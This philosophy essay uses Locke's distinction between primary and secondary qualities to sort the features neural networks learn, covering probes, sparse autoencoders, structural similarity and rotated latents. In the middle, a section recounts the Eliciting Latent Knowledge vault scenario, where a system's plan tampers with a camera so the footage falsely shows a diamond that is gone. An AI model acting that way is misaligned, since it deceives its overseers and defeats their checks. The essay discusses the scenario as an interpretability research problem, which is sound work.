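# Locke's primary and secondary qualities as a guide to which learned features track the world

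## Locke's two kinds of quality and what a learned feature is

Philosophers distinguish between primary and secondary qualities. Primary qualities, such as shape, size, motion and number, belong to an object whether or not anyone perceives it. Secondary qualities, such as colour, taste, smell and warmth, depend in some way on whoever perceives them. Galileo gave the first known argument for a version of the distinction in 1623, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities in Early Modern Philosophy* (2022), and the chemist Robert Boyle developed another in the 1660s. The best-known version, which scholars still argue about, is John Locke's, from Book II, chapter 8 of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689).

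A similar question arises for artificial neural networks, the programs behind present-day AI. Engineers train a network on examples instead of writing rules for recognising a face or continuing a sentence. The rules form during training, and so do features, which are patterns in the network's internal activity that vary with some property of the input. Some features may match the layout of the world. The form of others may depend on the people who labelled the examples, the camera that took the pictures, or the software that researchers use to look for features. Locke's distinction may help tell these apart. No published study appears to have used it to sort network features, so the comparison is an analogy and may well break down in places.

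### The snowball and the grain of wheat

Locke accepted, with reservations, the corpuscular physics of his day, which held that the physical world consists of minute particles, or corpuscles, whose size, shape and motion account for everything that bodies do. He thought this the most intelligible explanation available, though he saw that it could not explain why the parts of a body stick together. It also made colours and tastes hard to account for. Wilson (2016) notes in *Primary and Secondary Qualities* that it was unclear whether a particle too small to perceive could have a colour or a taste at all. The older theory, which the universities had inherited from Aristotle, avoided this problem because it held that an object passed its qualities on to the perceiver, so that the same redness was first in the apple and then in the mind.

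Locke distinguishes ideas from qualities, which the older theory treated as one. An idea, in his usage, is whatever the mind is immediately aware of when it perceives or thinks. A quality is the power in an object to produce an idea. A snowball's qualities include its powers to produce in us the ideas of white, cold and round. Locke admits that he will sometimes speak as though ideas were in things, and asks the reader to take him to mean the corresponding qualities. He speaks this way rather often, and much of the later disagreement over his meaning comes from it.

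Locke's first list of primary qualities has solidity, extension (taking up space), figure (shape), motion or rest, and number. Later lists add bulk, situation and texture, by which he means the arrangement of a body's small parts. Wilson counts 26 such lists in the chapter and finds them more regular than critics have acknowledged.

Locke counts a quality as primary because no body can lose it. If a grain of wheat is cut in two, he says, each half still has solidity, extension, shape and the ability to move. Grinding the grain with a mill or pestle until its parts are too small to perceive would not remove these qualities either. Eagle points out in *Locke on Primary and Secondary Qualities* that this is a limited claim. Division preserves the general quality but not its particular value, so each half has some shape but not the grain's own shape.

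Locke also concludes that because every piece of matter large enough to perceive has these qualities, the pieces too small to perceive have them too, though no amount of cutting could check this. Scholars disagree about what justifies the inference. Some read it as an induction from visible bodies to invisible ones, others as an analysis of what the word "body" means, and others as simply relying on the physics he had learned from Boyle.

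Bennett (2001), in *Two chapters on Issues in Empiricism*, thinks the main point doesn't depend on inseparability. A property that only some bodies have, such as his example of electric charge, could still be basic to how those bodies act on everything around them. This correction is useful for applying the distinction to networks, since very few of the things a network might track belong to all matter.

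### Powers, and what resembles what

Locke describes secondary qualities as "nothing in the objects themselves but powers to produce various sensations in us". His standard examples are colours, sounds, tastes and smells, and he also includes warmth and cold. These powers depend on primary qualities, which are the size, shape, arrangement and motion of parts too small to see. In his example, particles travel from a violet to the eye and nose and set the nerves in motion, which produces the ideas of blue and of a sweet scent. Locke believed that bodies act on one another only by pushing, so he thought the flower could affect the eye only through motion. He could not explain why one motion should produce blue and another yellow. He thought God might have attached the idea to the motion, much as God attached pain to the motion of a steel blade cutting flesh, even though pain does not resemble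 that motion.

The chapter also describes a third sort of quality, which readers tend to skip but which is important to Locke's argument. This is a body's power to change another body, rather than to affect a perceiver, such as the sun's power to melt or bleach wax. Nobody supposes that the softness of the wax resembles something in the sun. Locke claims that the sun's warmth has the same standing as its power to melt wax. People treat warmth as a real quality and the power to melt wax as a mere power because they can compare the sun with the wax and see that they differ. They cannot compare their idea of warmth with the sun in the same way, so they take it for a likeness.

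Locke concludes that our ideas of primary qualities resemble the qualities that cause them, while our ideas of secondary qualities do not. The chapter is famous for this claim, known as the resemblance thesis. He writes of secondary qualities, "There is nothing like our ideas, existing in the bodies themselves." His example is manna, a sweet plant sap that physicians of his day gave as a laxative. A round or square piece gives us the idea of a circle or a square, and a circle is the same thing in the mind as in the manna. When the piece moves, our idea presents its motion as it is. But what we call sweet in the manna is only the size, shape and motion of its small parts.

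The negative half of the thesis is fairly easy to accept, but the positive half is not. Wilson asks how his idea of a thing a metre long could resemble that length when his head is too small to hold a metre of anything. Berkeley objected in 1710 that an idea can be like nothing except another idea. Wilson and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both treat resemblance as a consequence of the distinction, not its foundation. If they are right, a defender of Locke could give up literal resemblance and still distinguish qualities that a body has in itself from qualities that are only powers to affect perceivers. Edwin Curley took the opposite view in an influential 1972 article, which made resemblance the basis of the whole distinction.

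### Fire, porphyry, almond, water

Locke supports the thesis with several examples. A fire that warms us at one distance hurts us when we come closer. Everyone agrees that the pain is in us and not in the fire. But the fire produces the warmth in the same way as the pain, so Locke asks why anyone should place the warmth in the fire and not the pain. He repeats the challenge with manna, which causes a sweet taste on the tongue and sickness and pain in the stomach. This challenge is more a demand for a reason than a proof, and it is probably the best of his examples.

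The next example is porphyry, a red and white stone whose colours vanish in the dark and return with the light. Locke thinks it absurd that the presence or absence of light should really alter the stone. Night and day, the stone has an arrangement of particles that can produce the ideas of red and white when light rebounds from it. Bennett finds a mistake in this argument, which works only if the stone has no colour in the dark. That follows only if colours are ideas. If the colour is a power, as Locke himself holds, the stone keeps it in the dark, just as sugar remains soluble when it is dry.

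Locke also argues from the example of an almond. Pounding it turns its clear white colour dirty and its sweet taste oily. Locke says the only real change a pestle can make to a body is to rearrange its parts, so the colour and taste must depend on the arrangement. Someone could reply that pounding evidently changes colours too, since it has just changed one. Bennett thinks Locke could answer only with a general appeal to corpuscular physics, which is most of what the example was supposed to support. Wilson thinks Locke meant the example only to answer people who doubt that mechanical changes could account for a change in colour or taste, not as direct evidence about resemblance.

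In Locke's last example, the one most people remember, the same water can feel cold to a hand that has been somewhere hot and warm to a hand that has been somewhere cold. If the warmth and cold were really in the water as we feel them, the water would be both warm and cold at once. Locke explains the difference by supposing that the feeling of warmth depends on how fast the minute parts of the nerves are moving. Water whose particles move faster than those in one hand and slower than those in the other will speed up the first and slow down the second, so it feels warm to the first hand and cold to the second. He adds that shape never varies in this way, since nothing feels like a square to one hand and a globe to the other.

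Curley argued in the same 1972 article that Locke did not intend the examples in these passages as an argument from disagreement. Many readers, including Berkeley, have taken them that way. On this reading, Locke argues that warmth and colour vary from perceiver to perceiver and shape does not, so the senses are trustworthy only about shape. Berkeley could easily reply that shapes vary too, since a square tower can look round from far away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Curley's case decisive but acknowledges that scholars disagree about what the examples do show.

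Eagle stays nearer to the older reading. In the cases of the fire and the water, he argues, the sensation changes while the object's primary qualities stay the same, so the sensation cannot correspond to those qualities alone. The water passage partly supports both readings. Locke opens it by saying that his distinction lets him account for why the same water feels different to each hand. He therefore treats the difference as something to explain rather than as a premise, which supports Curley's reading. His remark about the square and the globe fits that reading less well.

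Whichever reading of Locke is right, variation between observers is a weak test of whether a feature tracks the world. A network feature that changes when the camera moves might still track shape, because the shape's appearance changes too.

Bennett gives the distinction a sturdier basis. Much follows from a thing's being spherical. It rolls, it leaves round dents in soft wax, its cross-sections are circles, and it affects measuring instruments in predictable ways. Almost nothing follows from a thing's being red except how it looks. Red things do have further effects, such as when a red light stops a driver, but those effects depend on somebody seeing the colour. That is why a person can go a lifetime without noticing that they are colour-blind, but could not fail to notice an inability to tell large from small. The first record of colour-blindness dates from 1794, when the chemist John Dalton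 described his own case.

On Bennett's account, a quality is secondary when it affects the world almost entirely through its effects on perceivers. He accepts that this makes the difference between primary and secondary qualities one of degree. He also accepts that heat fits poorly on Locke's list of secondary qualities, because enough heat softens metal even when nobody feels it.

### Why the blue of a violet is not an illusion

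Wilson is firm that Locke's official view is that a brown table really is brown, and that its brownness is a power it has because of the arrangement of its parts. Some of Locke's phrasing in the chapter can suggest instead that colours are illusions. He says that heat and whiteness are no more in the fire or the snow than sickness or pain is in manna. Sickness is plainly a state of the sufferer, so the comparison makes colour look like one too. Bennett thinks Locke simply slips at such points from describing the power to describing its effect.

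Later in the same book, in chapter 30, Locke divides ideas into real ones, which have a foundation in nature, and fantastical ones, which have none. He counts all simple ideas of sensation as real, the idea of white as much as the idea of round. Whether they are "constant effects" of things or "exact resemblances" of them, they let us tell things apart equally well, as long as the correspondence is steady. In chapter 31 he adds that such ideas are adequate, meaning that they fully correspond to what they represent. If sugar produces the ideas of whiteness and sweetness in us, sugar must have the power to produce them.

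In chapter 32, Locke supposes that a violet produces in one man the idea that a marigold produces in another, and vice versa. Both men would call the violet blue and the marigold yellow and would sort flowers equally well, and neither would have a false idea. (Locke doubted that people actually differ in this way.) He adds that the idea of blue is not false even if the person who has it wrongly believes that the blue is in the flower. Falsehood arises only in judgement, as when someone combines the shape of a horse with the bark of a dog and believes that such an animal exists.

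According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ideas of secondary qualities are reliable signs of real differences between bodies, even though they give no information about what those differences consist in. An idea can therefore reliably help us identify a body without resembling anything in it, as the idea of blue does with violets.

### From two kinds of idea to five terms

If we treat a network's features as the counterparts of Locke's ideas, resemblance and reliability distinguish two kinds of feature. A world-structured feature corresponds to an idea of a primary quality. In place of resemblance it has structural match, which means that the distances or order among internal states agree with those among the things represented. An observer-relative feature corresponds to an idea of a secondary quality. It reliably signals something real, but we can't say what that is without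 referring to a kind of perceiver or a point of view.

Networks need three more terms. Suppose that a packing company trains a network to grade apples from photographs.

| Term | Meaning | In the apple network |
|---|---|---|
| World-structured feature | Its internal relations match relations among the things themselves, whoever observes them and by whatever channel | Values that keep the order and spacing of the apples' real diameters, with any camera and at any distance |
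| Observer-relative feature | It reliably signals something real that only a kind of perceiver or a point of view defines | Values that rise with how red an apple looks to people in daylight |
| Channel artefact | It tracks how someone recorded or encoded the input, and not what they recorded | Values that rise with the yellow cast of one shed's camera |
| Misfire | A normally reliable feature takes the wrong value | The redness feature runs high for a green apple under a red lamp |
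| Tool artefact | It belongs to the analyst's method of decomposition and not to anything the network learned | A "leaf" entry in the analyst's software that matches nothing in the network's own computation |

The last three go beyond Locke. His account does include a channel, meaning everything between an object and whoever perceives it. Particles cross the air, strike the eye and move the nerves. But in his scheme every simple idea corresponds to a power in the object. For a network, the channel can include a lens, a sensor, the dye on a tissue sample, file compression, the written text, or the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into pieces for a language model. Any of these may leave marks of its own, and training favours whatever helps the network reach the right answer, which can include these marks.

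A misfire is analogous to an illusion, but Locke's account of simple ideas allows for almost no illusions. When lukewarm water feels cold to someone's hand, Locke sees no error, because the sensation is just the effect of that water on that hand. A network's feature, however, has a track record, so it can fall short of a standard. A misfire is an event rather than a kind of feature, since the redness feature that misfires under the red lamp is an ordinary observer-relative feature the rest of the time.

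Locke did not need the notion of a tool artefact because he took the mind to be immediately aware of its own ideas, but nobody has that kind of access to a network.

The analogy is also imperfect in another way. In Locke, the perceiver whose experience defines a secondary quality is also the one who has the idea of it. In the apple example, the network has the redness feature, but redness is defined by how apples look to people.

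### How researchers look inside a network

A network is a long series of arithmetic operations. A photograph enters as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each point in each colour. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, and passes the new list to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the final numbers are right most of the time. The weights then stay fixed, but each layer still produces a different list of numbers for each input. These lists are called the network's activations, or its internal activity. A list of *n* numbers is also a point in a space of *n* dimensions, so researchers speak of distances and directions inside a network.

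An embedding is the list of numbers that a network assigns to an item such as a word or a picture. In a language model, a tokeniser first cuts the text into pieces called tokens, and the model then looks up an embedding for each one. Training tends to place the embeddings of two items close together when treating the items alike reduces the network's error, so the embedding of "Monday" is usually closer to that of "Tuesday" than to that of "marble".

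The word "feature" is harder to pin down. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, concede that nobody has a satisfying formal definition. The obvious candidate would be the single neuron, that is, one number in the list. It fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A popular alternative is a direction in the space of activity. If *x* is the network's activity on some input and *w* is a direction, the strength of the feature is the weighted sum

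*w*·*x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

In the apple network, a redness direction would be a set of weights for which this sum is large for red apples and small for green ones. People usually also assume that a network combines concepts by adding their directions, and that the length along a direction gives the intensity of the concept. Both assumptions hold surprisingly often, but Sharkey and colleagues also cite models in which some concepts do not take this form, and features that need more than one dimension. The months of the year, for example, form a cycle, which a single straight line cannot do. A feature, then, is a direction, a curve or a region in a network's internal activity that varies with some property of the input.

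Behaviour alone does not reveal which features a network relies on. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a model can score well for a long time before anyone notices this, so researchers have built tools for examining a network's internal activity directly.

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a property off a network's activity. To probe the apple network for size, they would record the activity *x* at one layer for a thousand photographs of apples whose diameters they had measured. They would then choose weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w*·*x* + *b* best matches the measured diameters, and test the probe on photographs they had held back. If the readings are accurate, the information is present at that layer, and the activity is a sign of diameter in something like Locke's sense.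 The network may still not use that information, since probes find correlations, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, and a network's activity can carry plenty of information that never affects the output.

Researchers test whether a network uses a state by changing the state and observing the effect, which is called a causal intervention. In one example from Sharkey and colleagues, a language model reads "the capital of France is" and would normally continue with "Paris". The researchers replace some of the model's activity on this prompt with the corresponding activity from its run on "the capital of Italy is". If the model then answers "Rome", the activity they moved carries whatever distinguishes the two cases. The swap gives no information about what the two prompts share, such as that the answer is a city.

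A probe needs someone to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a small second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*d*ₘ.

Each *d* is a direction in the dictionary and each *a* says how strongly that entry is active. The dictionary has many more entries than *x* has dimensions, but for any given input nearly all the *a*'s are zero. In a common version, training makes the quantity

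‖*x* − Σ*a*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + λΣ|*a*ᵢ|

as small as it can. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many entries, and λ sets the balance between them. On the sentence "The bridge closed on Tuesday", one would hope to find an entry for bridges active, perhaps another for days of the week, and very little else. The reasoning behind the method is that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, provided that only a few are active at a time.

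Sparse autoencoders belonged to the most popular family of such methods in early 2025, and their faults were already well known. When researchers replaced part of GPT-4's activity with a reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million entries, its predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The entries also depend on the autoencoder's training text. Autoencoders trained on chat transcripts had good entries for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on general text mostly lacked them. A dictionary entry is therefore a hypothesis about the network that researchers still have to check by other means.

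### The diamond and the camera

The difference between tracking an object and tracking a picture of it matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an automated vault that guards a diamond. A network takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions by the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted footage people would judge to be good. Some sequences keep the diamond safe. Others lose it and either leave a fake on the pedestal or tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond, and all of these look the same on screen. Christiano and colleagues reason that a network that predicts the footage correctly even when the plan includes tampering must carry information about the tampering, and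 the problem is how to get that information out. People cannot train the network directly to answer the hard questions, because they do not know the answers. In the easy cases, where they do know, a network that reports where the diamond is gives the same answers as one that reports what a person watching the video would believe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, sees the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In Locke's terms, a network trained only on footage might have a feature for the place of the diamond, or it might have one only for the look of a diamond on a screen, and its owners could not tell which from good predictions in ordinary cases.

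## What it could mean for a feature to resemble the world

To tell whether the vault's network has a feature for the diamond or only for its picture, we need to know how a list of numbers could resemble either one. Berkeley, Locke's best-known early critic, thought that nothing in a mind could resemble anything outside it. *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* starts from the claim that the objects of human knowledge are all ideas, whether they come from the senses, from attention to the mind's own workings, or from memory and imagination. Berkeley then adds his likeness principle, that an idea can be like nothing except another idea. He defends it with a dilemma. If we can perceive the things that our ideas supposedly copy, those things are ideas themselves. If we cannot, he asks what sense it makes to call a colour like something invisible. He applies the argument to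 shape and motion too, so it covers Locke's primary qualities.

The objection is harder to answer for a network. Locke could say that the idea of a circle seems round, but the apple network's activity is a list such as (0.3, −1.2, 0.8), which doesn't seem to have any shape. Networks are the easier case in one respect. Berkeley's argument depends partly on the fact that nobody can step outside their own ideas to compare them with objects, whereas a researcher can measure an apple with calipers and put the result next to the activity that its photograph produces. Berkeley would count the caliper reading as one more idea, but the same would apply to every measurement in science, so this is no special reason to doubt measurements of networks. The researcher still lacks a sense of "like" that could apply to both an apple and a list of numbers.

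### A likeness between relations

The usual answer is that the relations among internal states resemble the relations among the things they represent. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman gave this idea its standard name, second-order isomorphism, in 1970. On their account, the internal state for a square only has to be closer to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a green flash or the taste of a persimmon, and need not be square itself.

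To state this exactly, write *d*(*a*, *b*) for how far apart two things are in some respect, such as the difference in diameter between two apples, and *f*(*a*) for the network's internal state when it receives *a*. The distances match if

‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*)‖ = *c* · *d*(*a*, *b*)

for every pair, with the same positive constant *c* throughout. A weaker condition asks only that the order of the distances agree:

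*d*(*a*, *b*) < *d*(*p*, *q*) exactly when ‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*)‖ < ‖*f*(*p*) − *f*(*q*)‖.

Suppose three apples are 60, 70 and 90 millimetres across, and the network's size feature takes the values 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8. The gaps of 0.2 and 0.4 are in the same proportion as the gaps of 10 and 20 millimetres, so the distances match, with *c* = 0.02. Values of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.9 would meet only the weaker condition. Values of 1, 2 and 3 would meet neither, because they rank the apples by size but don't preserve the larger gap between the second and third apples. Real networks match only roughly, so researchers usually report how strongly the two sets of distances correlate.

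The weaker condition is stricter than it seems. If there are enough towns, someone who knows only which pairs are farther apart than which other pairs could draw a good map of them. The map might be rotated, mirrored or at the wrong scale, but the arrangement would be right.

The constant *c* also answers one of Berkeley's lesser arguments. He claimed that number depends on the mind because the same length is one, three or thirty-six depending on whether we measure it in yards, feet or inches. But changing the unit changes only *c*, and a plank twice as long as another is twice as long in every unit. The likeness principle is much less persuasive when applied to relations, because three apples and three numbers that both run from least to greatest have the same order, not merely similar orders.

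Structural match does not by itself separate primary from secondary qualities, because colours also stand in relations to one another. Orange, for example, looks closer to red than to green. A network could reproduce all such similarities, but they would still depend on human eyes. A feature is world-structured only if the relations it matches in the world hold regardless of who is looking.

In a 2024 series of essays about how brains model themselves, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains why training can make part of a model resemble the world. When something in the world affects a set of sensory inputs, a learning algorithm that predicts those inputs gradually builds a model, and some part of the model often ends up plainly resembling the thing in structure. Byrnes calls this veridical correspondence. It arises because a model with the right structure predicts well. It could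 in principle arise by luck, but he considers that astronomically unlikely. Williams defends a similar view in *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, drawing on the mid-twentieth-century psychologist Kenneth Craik. On this view, mental representations are idealised models that exploit their structural similarity to their targets, and their core function is prediction.

Byrnes says that a model is veridical only *of* something in particular. His example is a well-known animation in which a dancer's silhouette seems to spin in depth. The spinning dancer is wrong as a model of the pixels on the screen, since nothing there rotates in three dimensions. One reader objected that the spinning dancer may be quite accurate as a model of the computer model behind the animation, and Byrnes replied that this was why he had specified the screen. Another reader asked how resemblance could explain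 our ability to think about whatever is inside a closed suitcase. Byrnes answered that the correspondence there is slight, and that he was not offering a complete theory of what makes a thought about something. He seems right to limit his claim this way. Structural match can show how accurate a feature is once we have said what it is supposed to be accurate about.

Prediction alone does not determine what a feature resembles. A network that predicts footage from the vault benefits from modelling both the diamond and the camera lens. If Byrnes is right, we should expect its features to resemble some of the causes of the footage, but we can't tell in advance which ones.

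### Newman's objection

Long before Shepard and Chipman named the idea that likeness lies in relations, it faced a serious objection. Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that all we know about the external world is its structure. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that on this view we would know almost nothing about it.

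Newman first explains what it is for two systems to have the same structure. A drawing has the same structure as a random group of people if it has one dot for each person and a line between two dots exactly when those two people know each other. This holds even if the dots are nothing like people and the lines are nothing like acquaintance.

Newman then points out that any collection with the right number of members can have any structure, because we can always find some relation that links them in the required pattern. To say that *some* relation gives the world the structure *W* therefore tells us only how many things the world contains. In *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, Demopoulos and Friedman explain that if Russell were right, logic could settle every question about the world once we knew the number of objects. This would include whether matter consists of atoms,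 which Newman assumed evidence should decide.

The same trick works on a network. Suppose four apples measure 60, 70, 80 and 90 millimetres, and a useless feature takes the values 5, 1, 9 and 3. In ordinary numerical order, these values don't match the order of the apples' sizes. But if we defined a new order that ran 5, 1, 9, 3, they would match perfectly.

Newman anticipates the objection that this new order is only a list. He calls a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, and he asks whether Russell could escape by allowing only real relations. Suppose there are four events named *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*, and a list links *a* with each of the others but links no other pair. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" links exactly the same pairs, and it is not a mere list. Demopoulos and Friedman show that we can likewise find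 a relation that is real in Newman's sense for any structure that can be listed. Russell would then have to distinguish important relations from trivial ones, and he could have no criterion for doing so if he knew only which things they link.

Newman's remedy is to admit that we know at least one relation directly. He suggests causal proximity, the relation between events that happen next to each other in space and time. Saying that the world has a certain structure under that relation is then informative. But he warns that this gives up much of what made Russell's theory attractive, since anyone who admits direct knowledge of one relation has to explain why we lack it for everything else. Votsis disputes the original objection in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, arguing that Newman fails to show that claims to purely structural knowledge are uninformative.

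The objection applies much less to Locke than to Russell, because Locke says which qualities he means. Demopoulos and Friedman stress that Russell's distinction between structure and quality is not Locke's distinction between primary and secondary qualities. In Russell's theory, external events have both structure and qualities, but we do not know what the qualities are. Locke distinguished between two kinds of quality that bodies have, and he thought we know perfectly well what shape and size are.

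Researchers who study networks are in Locke's position here, because they know what a millimetre is and have a formula for the distance between two internal states. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023), which compares how language models represent words with how human brains respond to language, replies to Newman that his objection works only against the claim that some relation or other matches, and that a match is far from trivial once we restrict the relations properly.

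This answer is good in principle, but a careless analyst can lose its benefit. An analyst can choose among dozens of layers, several measures of distance and many ways to select part of the activity, and may report only the combination that matched best. A flexible enough probe can also memorise the diameters of all the apples in its training set, which amounts to Newman's list again. An analyst can guard against these problems by naming the relation first and then testing it on new cases. The order 5, 1, 9, 3 fits the four apples perfectly, but it predicts nothing for a fifth apple of 75 millimetres.

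Philosophers of science have several views about what structures are, and *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) uses them to classify what researchers say about representations in networks. A structural realist holds that structures exist in nature and that science discovers them. When researchers describe representations as products of a network's architecture and training objective, the paper places that description nearer to structural idealism. The paper classifies ways of talking about networks, whereas Locke's distinction, if it carries over, would classify the features themselves. Both classifications may be needed, because a single network may have some features that fit the realist's description and others that fit the idealist's.

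### Rotated features

Even when everyone agrees on the relations, there may be no fact in the data about which individual features are the right ones. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. Suppose that the world has a few independent hidden variables, or latents, *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*ₙ), each following a standard bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). The data are a linear mixture of them, *x* = *Az*. Now take any rotation *R*, and write *R*ᵀ for the rotation that undoes it. Then

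(*AR*)(*R*ᵀ*z*) = *Az* = *x*.

If *R* is a rotation, the mixing matrix *AR* with the latents *R*ᵀ*z* produces the same data as the matrix *A* with the latents *z*. The rotated latents are also independent and follow standard bell curves, because a round Gaussian cloud looks the same from every angle. A researcher therefore couldn't tell the two descriptions apart with any amount of data.

For apples, let *z*₁ be diameter and *z*₂ be redness, both on a standard scale and, for simplicity, unrelated. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

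*u* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *v* = (*z*₂ − *z*₁)/√2.

A network might have one feature for *u*, which is high for big red apples, and another for *v*, which is high for apples that are red for their size. This network would predict photographs exactly as well as one with separate features for diameter and redness.

The problem is an old one in factor analysis, the branch of statistics that explains many measurements by a few hidden causes. *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) calls it the main source of non-identification there. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) accepts that rotations remain after a standard choice of scale for the latents, and measures the distance between two solutions in a way that ignores rotation.

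Rotation preserves structural match because it leaves every distance unchanged. Suppose one apple has *z* = (1, 1) and another has *z* = (1, −1), so they are 2 units apart. In the rotated coordinates *u* and *v*, they are at about (1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41), which are still 2 units apart. A network's activity as a whole can therefore match the world perfectly even if none of its axes corresponds to a property anyone would name.

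Rotation also doesn't stop a researcher from finding diameter with a probe. Since *z*₁ = (*u* − *v*)/√2, a probe trained on measured diameters will recover the diameter exactly from *u* and *v*. Rotation is a problem for anyone who hopes to discover a network's features without labels and then treat each one as a separate property of the world.

Mixed features can also cause practical harm. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one internal variable mixes the cup's position with the knife's, a correction meant for the cup may shift the knife too.

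Locke's case of the violet and the marigold, which philosophers now call the inverted spectrum, is similar. The violet gives one man the idea that the marigold gives the other, and vice versa, yet both sort flowers the same way, just as the two apple networks predict the same photographs. Locke adds that nobody could discover the swap, because one man's mind cannot pass into another man's body to see what appearances his organs produce. If the inversion keeps all the relations among colours, structural match can't detect it either.

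Locke's case of swapped colours differs from the case of networks in two ways. Researchers can inspect the insides of two networks and compare them, which Locke thought impossible with two men's minds. Human colours are also asymmetric. The strongest yellows look light and the strongest blues look dark, so a man whose blues and yellows were swapped, but whose lights and darks were not, would reveal the swap when asked which of two flowers was paler. An inversion that never showed in behaviour would need a symmetry that human colour vision probably doesn't have. The round Gaussian distribution is unchanged by any rotation or reflection, which makes it the worst case for identifying individual features.

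### What singles out the axes

So anything that breaks the rotational symmetry can help. Zheng and colleagues survey the assumptions that have worked. One is that the latents are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a bell curve. The lines of equal probability for two such latents are diamonds instead of circles, so a rotation can be detected because it moves the corners. Other methods use extra labels, experiments that change one latent at a time, pairs of views of the same scene, or restrictions on how the latents produce the data. In factor models, some conditions of this sort fix the latents except for their order and signs.

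*Conditionally Identifiable Latent Representation for Multivariate Time Series with Structural Dynamics* (2026) shows that observing data over time does not in general help identify the latents if they change by linear rules with Gaussian noise. A rotation of the latents, with a matching change to the rules, gives the same data. The paper also asserts that this remains true if each latent may depend only on its own past, which seems too strong. Suppose one latent keeps 0.9 of its value from one step to the next and another keeps 0.1. After a 45-degree rotation, each new latent keeps 0.5 of its own value and adds or subtracts 0.4 of the other's, depending on the direction of the rotation. Each now depends on the other's past, so the restriction rules out the rotated description. The assertion does hold if all the latents fade at the same rate.

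Equal rates are exactly what the best-known recent result assumes. It concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. These networks learn to produce similar internal states for related inputs, such as neighbouring frames of a video, and never have to redraw the input. A version called LeJEPA also pushes the states towards a round Gaussian cloud, which stops the network from giving every input the same state. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, consider a world of independent Gaussian latents that change by

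*z*′ = *ρz* + √(1 − *ρ*²) *η*,

where *η* is fresh Gaussian noise and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, says how much of the old state survives. An unknown process, which may be highly nonlinear, turns the latents into images or other data. Klindt and colleagues prove that a network which perfectly meets both of LeJEPA's aims must have the internal state *Qz*, where *Q* is a rotation, possibly combined with a mirror reflection.

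The reason is that curved features are harder to predict. Any feature of the latents splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, which make up shares *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃, … of its variance. Its correlation between one moment and the next is

*w*₁*ρ* + *w*₂*ρ*² + *w*₃*ρ*³ + …

When *ρ* = 0.9, a purely linear feature has a correlation of 0.9, while one that is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of only 0.855. Training favours the higher correlation, so it makes the features linear. This makes Byrnes's claim about prediction precise, at least for one idealised world.

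The proof allows for some imperfection. If *δ* is the shortfall in predicting the next state and *ε* measures how far the states are from having equal, uncorrelated spread, then for some *Q* the average squared error is at most *D* + (*ε* + *D*)², where *D* = *δ*/(2*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)). With *ρ* = 0.9, *δ* = 0.018 and *ε* = 0.05, the bound is about 0.12. With *ρ* = 0.99 and the same *δ* and *ε*, it rises to about 1.8, so the guarantee is weak when neighbouring frames are almost identical.

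Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent latents, unchanging statistics and additive noise, only the Gaussian world guarantees linear recovery. The only distribution that ensures an undistorted map therefore also leaves the map's axes undetermined. This matters for the robot with the cup and the knife, but not for a system whose plans have costs that depend only on something like the distance to a goal. A fourth theorem confirms that such a system can plan just as well on a rotated map.

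If the world is not Gaussian but training makes the network's states Gaussian anyway, the states distort the spacing between values. *Identifiability Without Gaussianity* (2026) measures this distortion by replacing each value of a variable with the value of the same rank in a Gaussian distribution. No linear readout can then recover the original values exactly. The replacement preserves order along each variable, so the network would still rank the apples correctly by size but get some of the gaps between them wrong.

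Zheng and colleagues propose a method, DSReg, that recovers the axes without assuming a lopsided distribution. It uses the set of observations that each latent affects, which they call the latent's footprint. Suppose that diameter affects an apple's width in the picture and its price, while redness affects its hue and its price. There are then four links between latents and observations. The mixtures *u* and *v* would each affect width, hue and price, giving six links. DSReg searches the possible rotations for the one with the fewest links.

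Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers every latent, apart from order and sign, if two conditions hold. First, no two latents may have exactly the same footprint, though footprints may overlap or one may contain another. Second, effects must not cancel exactly. If an apple's price were diameter plus redness, for example, an apple could grow larger and equally less red without changing in price, and a mixed latent would seem to affect less than it does. In their experiments, DSReg improved recovery of individual latents without making the networks' predictions worse.

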